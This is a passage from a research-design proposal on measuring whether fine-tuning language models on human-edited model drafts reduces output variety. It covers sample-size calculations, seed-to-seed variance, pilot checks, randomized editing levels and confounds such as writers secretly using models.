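Ordinary test sets contain too few unusual cases to measure the second outcome in the table. If 2% of crisis messages need something other than the standard reply, a random sample of 1,400 crisis messages contains about 28 unusual ones. The team should collect several hundred of these unusual messages and report the results on them separately.

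Policy questions need a list of positions, which should come from people who wrote none of the demonstrations. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) studied how many annotators it takes to capture disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another. About 10 per item were enough to train a model to match the spread of labels, but ranking items by how much people disagreed took 20 to 50. Capturing rare opinions may also take the larger number. If 4% of people hold a view, a panel of 10 has a 34% chance of including at least one of them, while a panel of 50 has an 87% chance.

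For stories, model judges could use the taxonomy of Jain and colleagues to decide which differences matter, with people checking a sample.

### How many prompts

Both models answer the same test prompts, so the team can compare them prompt by prompt. This cancels out much of the variation between easy and hard prompts. If the differences have a standard deviation s, detecting an average difference d takes about

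n = (z₁ + z₂)² s² / d²

prompts. Here z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a difference of 0.05 in story variety with a standard deviation of 0.25, the team needs (2.8 × 0.25 / 0.05)² = 196 prompts.

That standard deviation is a reasonable guess. Klypa and Cherednichenko report spreads of 2.3 to 2.8 for the number of distinct answers out of ten after ordinary SFT, or 0.23 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. If these are spreads across prompts and two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the differences between their scores will have about the same spread.

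Ruling out a 2-point loss of accuracy takes many more prompts, because the margin is so small. If exactly one of the two models is right on about 9% of the prompts, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3, the team needs about 1,400 prompts. If that happens on 20% of them, it needs about 3,100. Both figures assume a 5% risk of wrongly ruling out the loss and an 80% chance of ruling it out if the models are equally accurate.

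Sampling several answers to each question reduces the noise. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a test with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. This should help in most tests, since *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Rewordings of one question don't count as separate questions, though. When Miller accounted for related questions in a reading test, the margin of error tripled.

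With six primary outcomes, there would be a 26% chance that at least one showed a significant difference even if editing had no effect, assuming the outcomes are independent. A simple correction is to divide the 5% risk of a false positive among the six, which raises the number of prompts needed from 196 to about 303. In *evalci* (2026), a third of the gaps between neighboring models on a public leaderboard were no longer significant after a similar correction.

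### Why more prompts can't replace more runs

Two models trained on the same data with different seeds will differ by chance. If one is more repetitive, it will tend to be more repetitive on every prompt. Testing it on a million prompts would measure its repetitiveness very precisely, but wouldn't show whether the data had caused it.

If runs on the same data vary with a standard deviation r, and the team trains R models per set and tests them on n prompts, the variance of the difference between two sets is approximately

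2r²/R + s²/n

More prompts shrink only the second term. Suppose r is 0.03 on the scale of story variety. To detect a difference of 0.05 with 80% power, the team would need:

| Test prompts | Training runs per set |
|---|---|
| 250 | 27 |
| 400 | 12 |
| 800 | 8 |
| 1,600 | 7 |
| Unlimited | 6 |

The figure of 196 prompts therefore assumes no variation between runs. With 800 prompts, the team would train 32 models, eight for each set. Because of the four-set design, the average effect of narrow content can be estimated from all 32 models, which halves the variance due to training runs, provided the effect is similar in both styles.

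Random variation between training runs can be larger than the effects researchers want to measure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model on the same data with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They abandoned five conclusions they had already written down, and calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 runs per condition. Detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

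With that much noise, ruling out a 2-point loss would take about 60 runs per set even with unlimited questions. Some other tests are far more stable. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, the standard deviation on a trivia test was 0.1 points for one training method and 1.6 for another. At 1.6, about eight runs per set would be enough. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances across five seeds that correspond to standard deviations from 0.3 to 4.3 points, depending on the task. Safety results also vary with the seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 after training that was otherwise identical.

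The team therefore needs a pilot that measures the noise in each outcome separately. Three runs aren't enough, since the 95% interval around Kirouane and Petrocheilos' standard deviation of 4.4 points is 2.3 to 27.7. With ten runs, the interval would be about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. The pilot might also find noise that is easy to remove. In their run that scored 68.7, the model left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. Scoring format separately from correctness might have made the results more stable.

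The pilot can also test the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier procedure with two useful checks, a comparison with no real difference and one with a known difference. The team could split ten models trained on the same set into two groups and confirm that the analysis shows no difference between them. It could then train a few models on stories that all take place in a lighthouse. If the variety measure can't detect that lack of variety, it won't detect the effect of editing either.

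### Varying how much people edit

If the drafts cause the harm, it should shrink as editors change more of the text. But sorting the edited answers by the share of text changed would be misleading, because editors change bad drafts more. Occhipinti and colleagues found that heavy editing made dialogues seem less machine-like by 0.60 points and light editing by 0.25, but the heavily edited dialogues had also seemed more machine-like before editing.

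The team should assign the amount of editing at random. For some prompts, editors would correct only errors, much like GPT-4's minimal edits in Ren and colleagues' experiments. For others, they would rewrite about half the draft, and for the rest they could discard it and start again. The team should compare results by the instructions editors were given, even if editors didn't follow them exactly, because Artemova and colleagues' editors changed far more than the guidelines recommended.

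The share of words changed is also a poor measure of how much a person contributed. When Artemova and colleagues had two models edit the same drafts, GPT-4o changed about 60% of the text and Llama 3.1 about 80%. The team should therefore also count how many of a draft's main points, settings or positions survive editing. If variety recovers only when editors replace these, a company gains little by paying for more rewording.

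How the draft appears on screen could also matter. Schroeder and colleagues compared different ways of showing GPT-4's suggestions, including as text and as labels already highlighted on each question. A similar test for prose could put the draft in the answer box for some editors and beside an empty box for others.

For each amount of editing, the team should also measure how likely the trained model is to produce the original drafts. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) found that fine-tuning a translation model on corrected translations also made the uncorrected versions more likely, although the model had not been trained on them. If edited answers have the same effect, a model could learn some of the errors that editors removed.

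### A cheaper version

A small research group could start with Artemova and colleagues' existing collection, which has a human answer, a model draft and an edited draft for each of 2,187 prompts. The group could hold out 400 prompts for testing, have a model reword the human answers, and fine-tune an open base model with 1 to 8 billion parameters ten times on each of the human, reworded and edited sets. These 30 short training runs would need no new annotation except quality ratings.

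This would leave out the selected set, because the collection has only one human answer per prompt. However, *Mind the Gap* (2025) provides 50 human stories for each of 53 writing prompts. The group could choose ten stories per prompt at random for one set and ten with similar plots for another. Comparing models trained on the two sets would show whether narrow content is harmful even when people wrote every word, which Springer and colleagues didn't test.

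A loss of variety in this version would be a good reason to pay for the full experiment. Finding no loss would be less informative, because the drafts in the collection were probably more varied than those of a single current assistant, and the editors rewrote most of the text.

### What could make the results misleading

Writers may secretly use a model, which would make the from-scratch set resemble the edited one and hide a real effect. Schaeffer and colleagues gave up on a human baseline for this reason. If a fifth of the supposedly human answers are edited drafts, a true difference of 0.05 shrinks to about 0.04, and the number of prompts needed to detect it rises from 196 to about 306. Detection software is unlikely to solve the problem, because Artemova and colleagues found that it misses text edited by experts. It would be safer to pay writers by the hour, record their keystrokes as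 Padmakumar and He did, and have some of them work under supervision. Comparing the supervised answers with the others would also show whether the others are suspiciously uniform.

Mistakes can also raise a variety score, so Tan and colleagues removed unacceptable outputs before measuring variety, such as math problems with no solution and comments that misdiagnosed a student's writing. They also masked superficial details, including names, numbers and quotations. Embedding similarity among the models' essay comments was 27% to 50% higher than among the teachers' before masking and 48% to 59% higher afterward, so some of the models' apparent variety came from quoting different essays.

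When answers are filtered, a judge may reject a good one for being unusual. Tan and colleagues read all 1,616 math problems on which their three model judges disagreed, and overturned the majority's verdict in 26% of them. People should therefore review disputed answers without knowing which model wrote them. The team should also report how many of each model's answers the filter rejects, since a model that writes few acceptable stories isn't much use even if those stories all differ.

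Different measures of variety can give opposite results. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small older model, on its own output. After nine rounds, samples of 13,000 words contained 24% fewer distinct words, which suggests less variety, but the chance that two randomly chosen words were the same had fallen by almost half, which suggests more. The model had lost rare words and was using the common ones more evenly. A researcher could report either result as the effect on diversity, which is a strong reason to name the primary measure in advance.

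Finally, a result from small models may not hold for large ones. In Occhipinti and colleagues' experiment, the perplexity advantage of training on edited dialogues was about 2.5 for the two smaller models but only 0.7 for the largest. They concluded that editing matters less as models grow, but they tested each model on its own kind of dialogue, so the test texts differed. In the human ratings, the advantage was no smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

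The team should run the four-set experiment on at least three sizes of one model family to see whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. If there is a clear trend, a company could train only the from-scratch and edited versions at full size. It could probably afford just a few runs of each, so it would also need to know whether large models vary less from run to run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured that variation in only one large model, and they caution against assuming it is the same in others.
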